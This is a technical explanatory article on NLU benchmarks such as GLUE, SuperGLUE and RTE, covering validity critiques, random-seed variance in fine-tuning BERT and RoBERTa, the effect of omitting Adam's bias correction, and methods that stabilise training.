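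Raji and colleagues write that a collection of tasks such as GLUE can show that a model generalises across the tasks it includes, and they don't deny that benchmarks are useful. They object to the word "general", and it is hard to see how any score could resolve that objection.

Bowman, who helped to create both suites, and Dahl are more optimistic about repairing benchmarks. They propose four criteria:

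- A good score should mean that the model does the task reliably on any reasonable text of the same kind, without shortcuts.
- The labels should be correct, and the scoring should allow for real ambiguity.
- The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
- It should discourage models with harmful social biases.

In "What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" (2021), Bowman and Dahl argued that a benchmark should test the ability it claims to test, be labelled accurately, have enough examples to detect small improvements, and discourage socially biased models. They believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria. MNLI fails the first because its examples contain artefacts, which are patterns that let a model guess the label without doing the task. They estimated that a few thousand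 examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% needs about a hundred times as many. RTE's development set has only 277 examples. SuperGLUE makes developers submit answers to Winogender, a test for gender bias, but most papers leave out the result.

Bowman and Dahl reject the popular remedy of collecting only examples that current models get wrong, as in ANLI, because a new model can do well on such a test just by making different mistakes from the old one. They prefer larger datasets with more careful labels, and estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Raji and colleagues agree with them about most of GLUE's faults but think that no amount of expansion would help, because a fixed dataset can't represent an open-ended ability. They would rather test models on specific, practical tasks.

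### Which objections affect a comparison of two models

The argument from construct validity matters much less to someone choosing between two encoders if they don't care whether either one understands English. If both encoders are fine-tuned the same way and one does better on GLUE, it is better at those tasks, whatever they represent. Entailment tests also separate stronger models from weaker ones. Madaan and colleagues found that scores rose with size in both the Llama and Mistral families on nearly all of the five tests they used.

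Annotation artefacts also have a limited effect on a ranking, because both models can exploit them. In the experiment by Gururangan and colleagues, the three networks ranked in the same order on the hard part of MNLI as on the whole. But the easy examples made the networks look more alike than they were. The best led the worst by only 5.0 points on the whole matched set, compared with 8.3 on its hard part.

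McCoy and colleagues trained two versions of BERT, one with the HANS-like pairs and one without. The two versions scored within 0.3 points of each other on MNLI, but one was far better at recognising entailment. Similar scores can therefore support a claim that two models perform equally well on a dataset, but not that they are equally good at the skill the dataset is named after.

Label errors shrink differences too. Suppose that a share e of the labels in a two-answer task is wrong, and that the errors have nothing to do with which examples the models find hard. A model whose true accuracy is a then gets a score of

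a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The measured difference between two models is therefore 1 − 2e times the true difference, where e is the fraction of wrong labels. With 5% wrong labels, a true lead of 2 points becomes 1.8 on average, and a perfect model scores 95. On a small task, a few wrong labels can decide which model scores higher, though they favour neither in the long run.

Contamination is potentially worse, because it may not affect both models equally. Two encoders pretrained on the same text have had the same exposure, so comparing training methods on one corpus is fairly safe. Encoders from different organisations usually have different training text. If only one of them was pretrained on a copy of RTE's development set with the answers, it could score several points higher without being a better model, and running more seeds would not remove the advantage.

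## How much does a score change when only the seed changes?

On RTE, how much scores vary between seeds depends mainly on whether any runs fail. A run fails if it ends no better than always giving the most frequent answer. When every run succeeds, the scores of a model such as BERT-large have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from their mean) of one or two points. When some runs fail, it can be 7 to 18 points. On the largest tasks, the standard deviation is usually a few tenths of a point or less.

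### 2,100 runs of BERT

Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times, changing only the seeds. They used 25 seeds for the output layer's initial weights and 25 for the order of the training data, and ran all 625 combinations on each of RTE, MRPC and CoLA. On SST-2, which has far more training data, they used 15 seeds of each kind, for 225 runs. The table gives standard deviations on the development sets, in points.

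| Runs compared | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Same output-layer seed, different data orders | 6.6 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Same data order, different output-layer seeds | 6.7 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 0.24 |

A standard deviation of 6.9 points on RTE is about 19 of the 277 answers. The output-layer seed and the data order matter about equally, but fixing either one barely narrows the spread on RTE. Most of the spread therefore comes from how the two combine. An output-layer seed that works well with one data order may fail with another.

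Some seeds may still be better than others overall. Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst seed of each kind on each task, and found a statistically significant difference in all eight cases. But the best and worst of 25 seeds will differ noticeably through luck alone, and only two of the eight results remain significant after a correction for the 300 possible pairs of seeds. Stronger evidence is that one output-layer seed, number 12, came first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST-2. The output layer has the same shape for all four tasks, so this seed gave it the same initial weights each time. If the rankings were random, the chance of any seed doing so well would be less than one in a thousand.

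On RTE and MRPC, the scores formed two separate peaks, one of successful runs and one of failed runs that scored close to the majority baseline. With the worst seeds, a run was more likely to fail than succeed. Some CoLA runs failed too, while the SST-2 scores had a single peak and were close to normally distributed.

The standard deviation is a poor summary when scores cluster around two values. Suppose that 20% of RTE runs fail and score 53, while the rest score about 70, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation over all runs is then 7.0, close to the real figure, and the mean is 66.6. Few runs score near that mean, and successful runs typically differ from their own average by about 2 points rather than 7.

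Researchers can often spot a failing run early. On CoLA, Dodge and colleagues could identify failures halfway through the first of three epochs. They used this to search for good runs with less computing time. On MRPC, with enough computing time for 20 full runs, the best strategy they found was to start 41 runs, train each for 30% of the full length, and finish only the 11 most promising.

### The best run against published scores

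The highest score kept rising with more runs, even after hundreds of them. The next table compares the best runs with development scores other researchers had published. The first row comes from Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, and the second from the paper that introduced RoBERTa.

| Model | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, Phang and colleagues | 70.0 | 90.7 | 62.1 | 92.5 |
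| BERT-large, RoBERTa paper | 70.4 | 88.0 | 60.6 | 93.2 |
| BERT-large, best run of Dodge and colleagues | 77.3 | 91.4 | 67.6 | 95.1 |
| XLNet | 83.8 | 89.2 | 63.6 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | 86.6 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 96.4 |

On RTE, the best of 625 BERT runs got about 20 more answers right than the published BERT models. Phang and colleagues had obtained one of the published scores, 70.0, by restarting BERT 20 times on each small task and keeping the best run. The newer models were still well ahead on RTE, but on MRPC and CoLA, BERT's best run beat the published score of XLNet, which was supposed to be better.

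The MRPC result is doubtful because the table seems to mix two measures. The 91.4 for BERT's best run is a mean of accuracy and F1, as is the 90.7 in the first row (the mean of 89.0 and 92.3). But He and colleagues, in their DeBERTa paper, list BERT's 88.0 and RoBERTa's 90.9 as accuracy, and XLNet's 89.2 is probably accuracy too. F1 tends to be about three points higher than accuracy on this task, so a mean of 91.4 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90, which is below RoBERTa's score and only slightly above XLNet's 89.2. He and colleagues also report a lead over XLNet that implies XLNet's accuracy is 90.8, which would put XLNet ahead of BERT's best run.

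CoLA is a clearer example because it has only one measure. The best BERT run on CoLA beat XLNet by 4.0 points and came within half a point of RoBERTa. A reader who saw only that run and the published XLNet score would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, or at least without good reason.

Seeds may not explain all of BERT's improvement over its earlier scores. On SST-2, the standard deviation was 0.28, so the best of 225 runs should be only about 0.8 points above the mean. That puts the average run at about 94.3, more than a point above either published score, so something besides luck must have helped. Dodge and colleagues scored each model many times during training (about 42 times per epoch on SST-2 and 10 on the other tasks), which may have raised their results because the highest of many scores from one run is usually better than the last. Their batch size of 16, compared with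 24 for Phang and colleagues, may also have helped. The same differences could account for part of the gain on RTE.

### Newer models and more tasks

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) tested two models on GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, with ten seeds per task. They fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-large. For Llama 3.2 3B, a text-generating model, they used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of added ones, here about 2.3 million.

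Bui and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of examples on which two runs give the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs. In the table, "SD" is the standard deviation of the score in points, and consistency is a percentage. They call their measure of spread "variance", but their formula takes the square root, so the figures are already standard deviations.

| Task | Training examples | RoBERTa: mean score | RoBERTa: SD | RoBERTa: consistency | Llama: SD | Llama: consistency |
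|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 250 | 94.6 | 3.95 | 91.5 | 2.03 | 89.8 |
| COPA | 400 | 73.0 | 16.83 | 64.9 | 5.17 | 86.8 |
| RTE, SuperGLUE setting | 2,490 | 72.9 | 16.67 | 70.1 | 2.77 | 71.7 |
| RTE, GLUE setting | 2,490 | 85.0 | 1.48 | 91.1 | 3.34 | 88.8 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 90.3 | 0.89 | 92.9 | 0.56 | 90.3 |
| WiC | 5,428 | 68.6 | 2.77 | 80.4 | 1.58 | 85.9 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 65.6 | 1.32 | 94.0 | 0.88 | 94.9 |
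| BoolQ | 9,427 | 83.1 | 7.35 | 86.8 | 1.62 | 81.1 |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 76.5 | 13.30 | 74.6 | 0.57 | 86.7 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 95.6 | 0.55 | 96.8 | 0.27 | 98.3 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 94.0 | 0.38 | 95.6 | 0.14 | 96.9 |
| QQP | 363,846 | 92.0 | 0.06 | 95.6 | 0.09 | 96.6 |

RTE is the same task in both suites, but RoBERTa scored 12 points lower in the SuperGLUE setting. An earlier version of the study, by Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), used five seeds and found a similar gap. The mean score was 84.0 in the GLUE setting, with a standard deviation of 0.47, and 69.6 in the SuperGLUE setting, with a standard deviation of 18.22.

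Failed runs probably explain the gap. In the SuperGLUE setting, the standard deviation of recall was 38 points, compared with 1 point in the GLUE setting. Recall varies that much only if some runs give almost every example the same answer. Suppose one of the five runs always answered "entailed", which is right for 52.7% of the development set, and another always answered "not entailed", which is right for 47.3%. If the other three averaged 82.7%, the mean would be 69.6 and the standard deviation 18.0, almost exactly what Zhou and colleagues reported. The successful runs would then have done nearly as well as those in the GLUE setting.

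The most likely reason for the failures is the learning rate, which was 0.00002 in the SuperGLUE setting and 0.00001 in the GLUE setting. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) raised the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 for BERT-large and to 0.00003 for RoBERTa-large, and between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed. Zhou and colleagues also list different data splits for the two RTE settings, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.

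Failed runs also explain why BoolQ and MultiRC, which aren't especially small, have such large spreads. On BoolQ, the standard deviation was 0.24 with five seeds and 7.35 with ten. Nine runs at about 85.4 and one at the majority baseline of about 62 would produce the ten-seed figures, so probably none of the first five runs failed. If one run in ten fails, five runs will all succeed 59% of the time.

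Because of such cases, training set size predicts the spread only loosely. Bui and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the two for RoBERTa. Still, on all three tasks with more than 60,000 examples, the standard deviation was at most 0.6 points for both models.

Much smaller models show a similar pattern. *PaPaformer* (Tapaninaho, 2025) used LoRA to fine-tune text-generating models of about 30 million parameters on 11 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. Changing the seed changed scores by up to 12%, though changes that large occurred only on tasks with small training sets. Tapaninaho therefore averaged scores over five seeds on most tasks, but used two seeds for MNLI and one for QQP.

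A spread of a few tenths of a point still matters when two models are close. *TabiBERT* (2025) introduces a Turkish encoder that led an older one, BERTurk, by 0.18 points on entailment tasks with a single seed. With five seeds, the lead shrank to 0.11 points, while each model's standard deviation was about 0.14. On word-labelling tasks, TabiBERT's deficit shrank from 0.25 points to 0.06. Neither difference was statistically significant.

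Averaging over tasks reduces the effect of the seed without removing it. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compares three versions of a model on the mean of seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, using two fine-tuning seeds:

| Version | Seed 42 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.95 | 69.32 |
| First variant | 68.89 | 69.35 |
| Second variant | 69.05 | 69.63 |

Changing the seed moved each mean by 0.4 to 0.6 points, more than the largest gap between versions under either seed. It also reversed the order of the original and the first variant. But all three means rose, so comparing a score from seed 42 with one from seed 44 would have been much more misleading than comparing two scores from the same seed. With only two seeds, it is hard to tell whether the scores of related models usually rise and fall together.

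### Equal scores with different answers

Du and Nguyen point out that the standard deviation of the scores can be zero even when runs behave completely differently. Suppose that on an entailment task, one run gets only the first half of the test examples right and another gets only the second half right. Both score 50%, so the seed appears to make no difference if you look only at the scores, but the two runs disagree on every example.

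Llama's standard deviation on RTE in the SuperGLUE setting was only 2.8 points, compared with 16.7 for RoBERTa, but its consistency was almost as low, at 71.7% against 70.1%. Llama's runs averaged 68.7% accuracy. If each run had made its errors independently on equally difficult examples, two runs would have agreed 57% of the time, so the real runs shared only some of their errors. This matters to a user who cares about particular answers, because replacing one Llama run with another would change more than a quarter of them while barely changing the score.

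Du and Nguyen measured how much BERT-large's scores vary with the seed, using half of each development set to choose the best point in training and the other half to test it. On RTE, ten runs averaged 71.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, but the predictions of any two runs differed on an average of 13.8% of the examples.

The choice of measure also affects which training method looks most stable. Du and Nguyen compared ordinary fine-tuning with four methods meant to stabilise it. On MRPC, Mixout had the smallest standard deviation, 0.7 points against 0.8 for Re-init, but Mixout's runs disagreed on more of the examples (8.8% against 7.1%). On RTE, a third method had a larger standard deviation than ordinary fine-tuning (2.8 points against 1.8), although its runs disagreed about as often.

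The measures diverged most when the runs were fairly stable. Du and Nguyen therefore recommend starting with the standard deviation and, if it is low, adding a measure that compares individual answers. They also recommend comparing the vectors inside the models, since two runs can give the same answers for different reasons.

Runs that score almost the same on one dataset can score very differently on another. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* describes 100 runs of the smaller BERT-base that all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on another 526. But on HANS, the test of entailment shortcuts, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

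### How much of the spread is a difference in quality?

Two runs can also get different scores without either being better. If they are equally accurate on entailment in general but get different examples wrong, one can score higher by chance on the 277 examples in the RTE development set.

The consistency figures make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose that a run gets example i right with probability pᵢ, independently of its other answers. On a task with two possible answers, two runs then disagree about that example with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), while the variance of one run's result on it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), half as much. If runs disagree on a share d of n examples, the standard deviation of the score is therefore

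√(d / 2n)

For RoBERTa on RTE in the GLUE setting, d is 0.089 and n is 277, so the formula gives a spread of 1.3 points (measured 1.5). It gives 0.9 on MRPC (measured 0.9), 0.4 on SST-2 (measured 0.55) and 0.07 on QQP (measured 0.06), but only 0.2 on QNLI (measured 0.4). So when no runs fail, most of the spread on these tasks is about what we would expect from equally good runs scored on a limited number of examples. In the SuperGLUE setting, the formula gives 2.3 points for RTE, far below the measured 16.7, because failed runs really are worse.

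*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) uses the same idea to estimate how much runs would differ on unlimited new examples. The method subtracts the variance expected from independent errors from the measured variance, then multiplies the result by n / (n − 1), where n is the number of test examples. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC. For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 on unlimited new examples. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread should remain on new examples.

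Choosing the best of many runs by development score gained little for BERT-base, where the top 15% of runs scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. For BERT-large, development and test scores were much more closely correlated, so choosing by development score helped find better models. Much of that benefit probably came from avoiding the bad runs.

### Variation that the fine-tuning seed does not control

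Repeating a run with the same seed does not always give the same score. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which causes rounding differences that can grow during training. *AQLoRA* (2026), which introduces a method for fine-tuning compressed text-generating models, reports a standard deviation of 0.24 points for three runs with the same seed and 0.25 for six runs with different seeds. Its training code did not use the slower operations that prevent these rounding differences. Some of the variation that researchers attribute to the seed may therefore come from rounding.

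Three runs are too few to measure spread accurately, as another result in *AQLoRA* shows. After three seeds, one method's variance appeared to be 71 times another's. The ratio fell to 1.9 with four seeds and 1.2 with six.

Varying the fine-tuning seed also doesn't measure the randomness of pretraining, which takes much more compute to repeat. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (*The MultiBERTs*, 2021) pretrained 25 copies of BERT-base with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times on GLUE, and the copies' average scores still differed. Most comparisons use only one pretrained copy of each model, so even hundreds of fine-tuning runs can't show whether a lead comes from the model's design or from a lucky pretraining run.

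## Why are small tasks such as RTE so sensitive to the seed?

The largest score differences between seeds on RTE come from failed runs, and the training setup caused many of the failures recorded for BERT. The usual three epochs on RTE give a model fewer than 500 updates, and the original BERT code made those updates much larger than the standard Adam optimizer would. When every run succeeds, a smaller spread remains, partly because the fine-tuned models really differ and partly because they are scored on only 277 examples.

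### The correction missing from BERT's optimiser

For each weight, the training software calculates a gradient, which shows how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Devlin and colleagues used a version of Adam, the standard optimiser in deep learning. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g, and another, v, of its square:

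new m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

new v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × g²

It then subtracts the learning rate times m / √v from the weight. Dividing by √v keeps the steps about the same size whether a weight's gradients are large or small.

Both averages start at zero, so they are too low at first, and v takes much longer to catch up. Suppose the gradient is the same at every update. After ten updates, m has reached 65% of g, but v has reached only 1% of g². Its square root is then a tenth of g, so the ratio m / √v is about 6.5 when it should be 1. Adam's inventors therefore included a bias correction, which multiplies the step at update t by

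√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

This factor is 0.15 at update 10 and 0.31 at update 100. With batches of 16, RTE training ends at update 468, when the factor is only 0.61.

Devlin and colleagues left out Adam's bias correction, which made every step on RTE too large, by a factor of 6.5 at update 10, 3.2 at update 100 and 1.6 at the end of training. MNLI training has about 73,600 updates under the same settings, and the correction factor passes 0.97 by update 3,000, so the omission matters for only the first 4% of training.

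BERT's usual schedule raises the learning rate from zero to a peak of 0.00002 over the first 10% of updates, called the warm-up, and then lowers it steadily to zero. On RTE, the warm-up is too short to make up for the missing correction. With the correction, the effective learning rate never exceeds about 0.0000056, while without it the rate reaches the full 0.00002 after 47 updates.

In *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to random guessing. The correction greatly reduced the spread of scores on RTE, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA. It made no detectable difference on MNLI, where the mean test score over three runs was 87.0 without it and 86.9 with it.

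The omission had also spread from Google's code to several popular libraries. Hugging Face's library changed its default in July 2019, but Zhang and colleagues list experiments by Phang and colleagues and by Dodge and colleagues among those that used the uncorrected version. The high failure rates from those years were therefore partly due to the software, and they may be a poor guide to how the same models would perform today.

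Adam's bias correction may not really correct a bias. Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, point out that the usual argument for it assumes that gradients stay about the same on average over the first updates, which is rarely true. They describe the correction as a hidden warm-up of the learning rate. When they pretrained a 160-million-parameter language model with Adam's default settings and an explicit warm-up, removing the correction made the result more sensitive to the learning rate but didn't change the best result. They didn't test fine-tuning, but their finding fits the BERT results. A learning rate of 0.00002 seems to be close to the highest that works for BERT-large on a small task, so many runs fail without the correction.

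### What happens in a failed run

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, examined ten failed RTE runs and found that the models never learned the training examples. The training loss stayed near 0.69 throughout. This is −ln(1/2), the loss of a model that gives both answers a probability of 50%. If the models had memorised the training examples but failed on new ones, their training loss would have been near zero.

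Mosbach and colleagues then compared the gradients in a failed and a successful run. The software calculates gradients from the output layer down, and in the failed run they were tiny by the bottom layers, a problem called vanishing gradients. The successful run also had small gradients until about update 70, but they then grew and were nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run by the end. RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, showed the same pattern.

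A failed run therefore keeps changing its top layers while the rest of the network hardly moves, and it has trouble recovering later. Mosbach and colleagues mapped the loss for weights between and around those of a failed and a successful model, and found the two models in valleys separated by a barrier of higher loss. By the time a run has settled in the bad valley, the learning-rate schedule is already reducing the size of its steps. This helps explain why Dodge and colleagues could spot failures so early in training.

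Mosbach and colleagues conclude that failed training causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its old abilities as it learns a new task. In an older explanation, the forgetting caused the failure. Failed models do get worse at predicting hidden words, BERT's pretraining task. But in three failed RTE runs, restoring the pretrained weights in the top ten or so of the 24 layers was often enough to recover that ability, and successful runs had the same damage in a milder form. If learning the new task caused the forgetting, the model should also do well on that task, but the failed runs had learned nothing.

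Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, suggest a reason for the small gradients. They found that in a collapsed run, where the model gives every example the same answer, its vectors for different examples become nearly identical. Suppose such a model gives every RTE pair a probability of 0.5 for "entailed". Each entailed example in a batch pushes that probability up, and each non-entailed example pushes it down equally hard. If the batch has eight examples of each kind, the pushes on the output layer cancel out and the loss stays at 0.69.

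In a failed RoBERTa run on COPA, the gradients from correctly and incorrectly answered examples opposed each other in 90% of updates, and the conflict was much milder in a successful run. A collapsed model would produce opposing gradients whatever had caused the collapse, so this comparison doesn't show whether the conflict or the collapse came first. Changing the training gives better evidence. Bui and Wang multiplied the gradients of correctly answered examples by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 over the run, so that they could not cancel the gradients of incorrectly answered ones early on. Over ten seeds, RoBERTa-large's standard deviation on COPA fell from 15.7 to 3.2 points, and its mean rose from 74.7 to 88.1.

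### Too few updates rather than too few examples

A small training set normally means few updates, because the number of epochs is usually fixed. Researchers had usually attributed the sensitivity to the size of the training set, but Mosbach and colleagues separated the two factors. They drew 1,000 training examples from each of CoLA, MRPC and QNLI and fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds per task. With three epochs, or about 188 updates, many more runs failed than on the full training sets.

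They then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many updates as the full training set would give. This took about 690 updates for MRPC, 1,600 for CoLA and 19,600 for QNLI, so the model saw each QNLI example more than 300 times. The spread returned almost to its original level. No runs failed on MRPC or QNLI, and one failed on CoLA. Development scores were still lower than with the full data, so more examples improve the model but aren't needed to prevent failures.

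The QNLI result is the clearest of the three. On MRPC, Mosbach and colleagues measured F1 but listed a majority baseline of 75. Always answering "paraphrase" gives an F1 of 81, so they could have overlooked some collapsed runs. On CoLA, the failure rate seems to have varied. A separate set of 25 runs on the full data had a mean of 45.6 and a standard deviation of 25.6, which implies about six failures.

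The experiment didn't include RTE, but the same reasoning should apply because training on RTE takes fewer updates than on any of the three full tasks. Extra updates could help by lengthening the warm-up, which is a fixed share of training, so that the learning rate rises more gradually. They could also help by giving a run that starts badly more time to recover. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

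Model size also matters. Mosbach and colleagues left out the smaller BERT-base because their own runs confirmed earlier reports that it was stable. A small training set is therefore risky mainly when combined with a large model and a short, aggressive schedule.

### Why successful runs still differ

BERT-large has enough weights that many different settings of them fit RTE's 2,490 training examples. The seed affects which setting a run reaches, so two runs can both fit the training examples and still give different answers to new ones.

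Among 450 BERT models fine-tuned on RTE, Mosbach and colleagues found that models with almost the same final training loss had noticeably different development accuracy. The runs also differed in learning rate, number of epochs and use of the bias correction, so the seed was not the only cause. But accuracy also varied among ten successful 20-epoch runs that differed only in their seeds.

Longer training did not make the models worse on new examples, even when the training loss fell to 0.00001. This is surprising, because a model trained too long on a small dataset often starts to memorise its quirks. It also means that nobody can choose the best of several finished runs by training loss, which is about equally good for all of them.

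### How precisely 277 examples can measure a model

If a model's true accuracy on RTE is 70%, its score on a random sample of 277 examples has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 277), or 2.8 points. For a model that gets 90% right on MNLI's 9,815 matched development examples, the standard error is only 0.3 points.

This sampling error is different from seed variance. All the runs answer the same 277 questions, so if those questions happen to be easy, every run scores too high, and comparing seeds will not reveal it. If pᵢ is again the probability that a run gets example i right, and p is the average of these probabilities, the variance of a single answer has two parts:

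p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) comes from luck within a run, which makes scores differ between seeds. The variance of the pᵢ comes from some examples being harder than others, so it depends on which examples are in the development set.

For Du and Nguyen's BERT-large runs on RTE, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is half the disagreement rate of 13.8%, or 0.069. At their mean accuracy of 71.3%, the variance of the pᵢ is therefore 0.136. With 277 examples, random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and variation from the choice of examples has one of 2.2 points. Averaging over many seeds brings the first close to zero but does not reduce the second, which also limits any claim that two models are equally good in general.

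Jordan gives a way to predict the luck within a run from the error rate alone. It assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group: if 30% of runs label a certain kind of pair "entailed", then 30% of such pairs really are entailed. Suppose that a share q of the runs says "entailed". A run is wrong if the pair is entailed and the run says it is not, which has probability q(1 − q), or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. The error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), which is also the rate at which two runs disagree. On a two-answer task with n examples, it can replace the disagreement rate in the earlier formula, so equally good runs should have a standard deviation of

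√(error rate / 2n)

For RTE at 70% accuracy, the formula gives 2.3 points. Jordan tested it on 511 two-answer tasks made from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it predicted the measured spread almost perfectly. Its estimate is probably too high for fine-tuned BERT models, since Du and Nguyen's runs were wrong about twice as often as they disagreed with each other. Those runs all started from the same pretrained weights, which may be why they share so many errors.

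These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much runs really differ in quality when none fail. With the bias correction and 20 epochs, Mosbach and colleagues measured a mean of 67.3 on RTE and a standard deviation of 2.7 points. By Jordan's formula, luck on 277 examples would produce a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Subtracting the variances would leave a standard deviation of 1.2 points for real differences in quality. If their runs disagreed only as often as Du and Nguyen's, luck would account for 1.6 points and real differences for 2.2.

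Jordan's strongest evidence that apparent differences between models can be mostly luck comes from image classification. Across 60,000 fully trained models, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.15 points on the CIFAR-10 test set, but only an estimated 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of new photographs. The quarter of models that scored best on one half of the test set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half.

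His finding that nearly all of BERT-large's spread was real comes from MRPC, so it isn't direct evidence about RTE. BERT-large's accuracy also varied by more than 15 points between runs, which suggests that bad runs account for most of the spread. The finding doesn't show how much good runs of BERT-large differ.

### What makes runs more stable

The most basic remedy is to restore the bias correction and train for longer. Mosbach and colleagues recommend doing both with a small learning rate, training for 20 epochs, or about 3,100 updates on RTE. Over 25 seeds, the standard deviation fell from 4.5 to 2.7 points and the mean rose from 50.9 to 67.3.

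The drop in the standard deviation understates the improvement. The original runs had a mean of 50.9, below the majority baseline of 53, so most of them must have failed. Runs that all fail get similar scores, so a low standard deviation is not a sign of good training in this case. The improvement was easier to see on CoLA, where the standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights in the top one to six of BERT's 24 layers, and in a small layer just below the output layer, with new random ones. Training converged faster, and the worst runs improved the most. This may be because the top layers are too specialised in predicting hidden words. Replacing too many layers made results worse, because lower layers hold more general knowledge of language.

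Other methods keep the model close to its pretrained weights or make it less sensitive to small changes. Mixout resets a random selection of weights to their pretrained values at each update. *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that adds random noise inside the network and penalises the model if the noise changes the vectors in higher layers.

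A researcher can also fine-tune on MNLI first and then on RTE. This gives by far the largest gain in accuracy, as it did for BERT-large's test score, but it uses hundreds of thousands of extra labelled examples.

The table gives RTE results in points. Zhang and colleagues chose settings on half of the development set and computed scores on the other half, which has 139 examples. Results are comparable only within a study.

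| Study and model | Training | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues, BERT-large, 25 seeds | Original settings, no correction | 50.9 | 4.5 |
| | Mixout | 65.3 | 7.9 |
| | Correction and 20 epochs | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, BERT-large with correction, 20 seeds | Three epochs | 69.5 | 2.5 |
| | Longer training | 72.3 | 1.9 |
| | New top layers | 72.6 | 1.6 |
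| | New top layers and longer training | 73.1 | 1.3 |
| | MNLI first | 81.8 | 1.7 |
| Hua and colleagues, BERT-large, 25 seeds | Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.1 | 1.8 |
| | Mixout | 71.4 | 1.7 |
| | Noise penalty | 73.3 | 1.6 |
| Bui and Wang, RoBERTa-large, 10 seeds | Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.2 | 15.4 |
| | Noise penalty | 77.4 | 15.9 |
| | Majority vote of nine ordinary runs | 81.2 | 1.1 |
| | Scaled gradients | 83.6 | 1.6 |

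How much a remedy helps depends on whether ordinary runs fail. In the experiments by Hua and colleagues, a single run at 53% would have pushed the standard deviation above 3 points, higher than reported, so no ordinary runs failed. Mixout and the noise penalty raised the mean by one to three points and hardly changed the spread. In Mosbach and colleagues' comparison, Mixout raised the mean by 14 points, but some runs evidently still failed. Its best run scored 74.4, against 71.1 for the longer training with the correction, so a researcher comparing only the best runs would have chosen the less reliable method.

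Zhang and colleagues found that several published remedies, including Mixout, helped less once the optimiser's bias correction was restored. They suspect that these methods had been compensating for the missing correction. Starting from a model fine-tuned on MNLI kept its advantage, presumably because it adds information about the task.

### Newer models

Omitting the bias correction cannot explain every failure in newer models. RoBERTa's original settings use 0.98 instead of 0.999 in the formula for v, so v rises from zero to its long-run level sooner. The correction factor is already 0.93 at update 100, and leaving it out makes little difference after that. Consistent with this, Mosbach and colleagues found that the correction helped RoBERTa less than BERT.

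Even with the correction, some RoBERTa-large runs still seem to fail on RTE. Zhang and colleagues trained the model for about 13 epochs with a warm-up, and over 20 seeds it averaged 78.2 with a standard deviation of 12.1. Three or four failed runs would produce roughly these figures. When they reinitialized the top layers before training, it averaged 83.5 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The successful runs must have scored about the same without this change.

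The failures in Zhou and colleagues' SuperGLUE runs probably occurred even with the correction. The runs lasted ten epochs and used the default optimiser from a 2023 version of Hugging Face's library, long after the default had changed to include the correction.

Bui and Wang report that they followed the advice of Mosbach and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, yet RoBERTa-large's standard deviation on RTE was still 15.4 points. They didn't test the advice fully, because they trained for only ten epochs on RTE, half the number Mosbach and colleagues recommend, and three on MRPC and CoLA, and their listed settings include no warm-up. Even so, together with Zhang and colleagues' result, this is good evidence that correcting the optimiser and training for somewhat longer aren't enough to stabilise RoBERTa-large.

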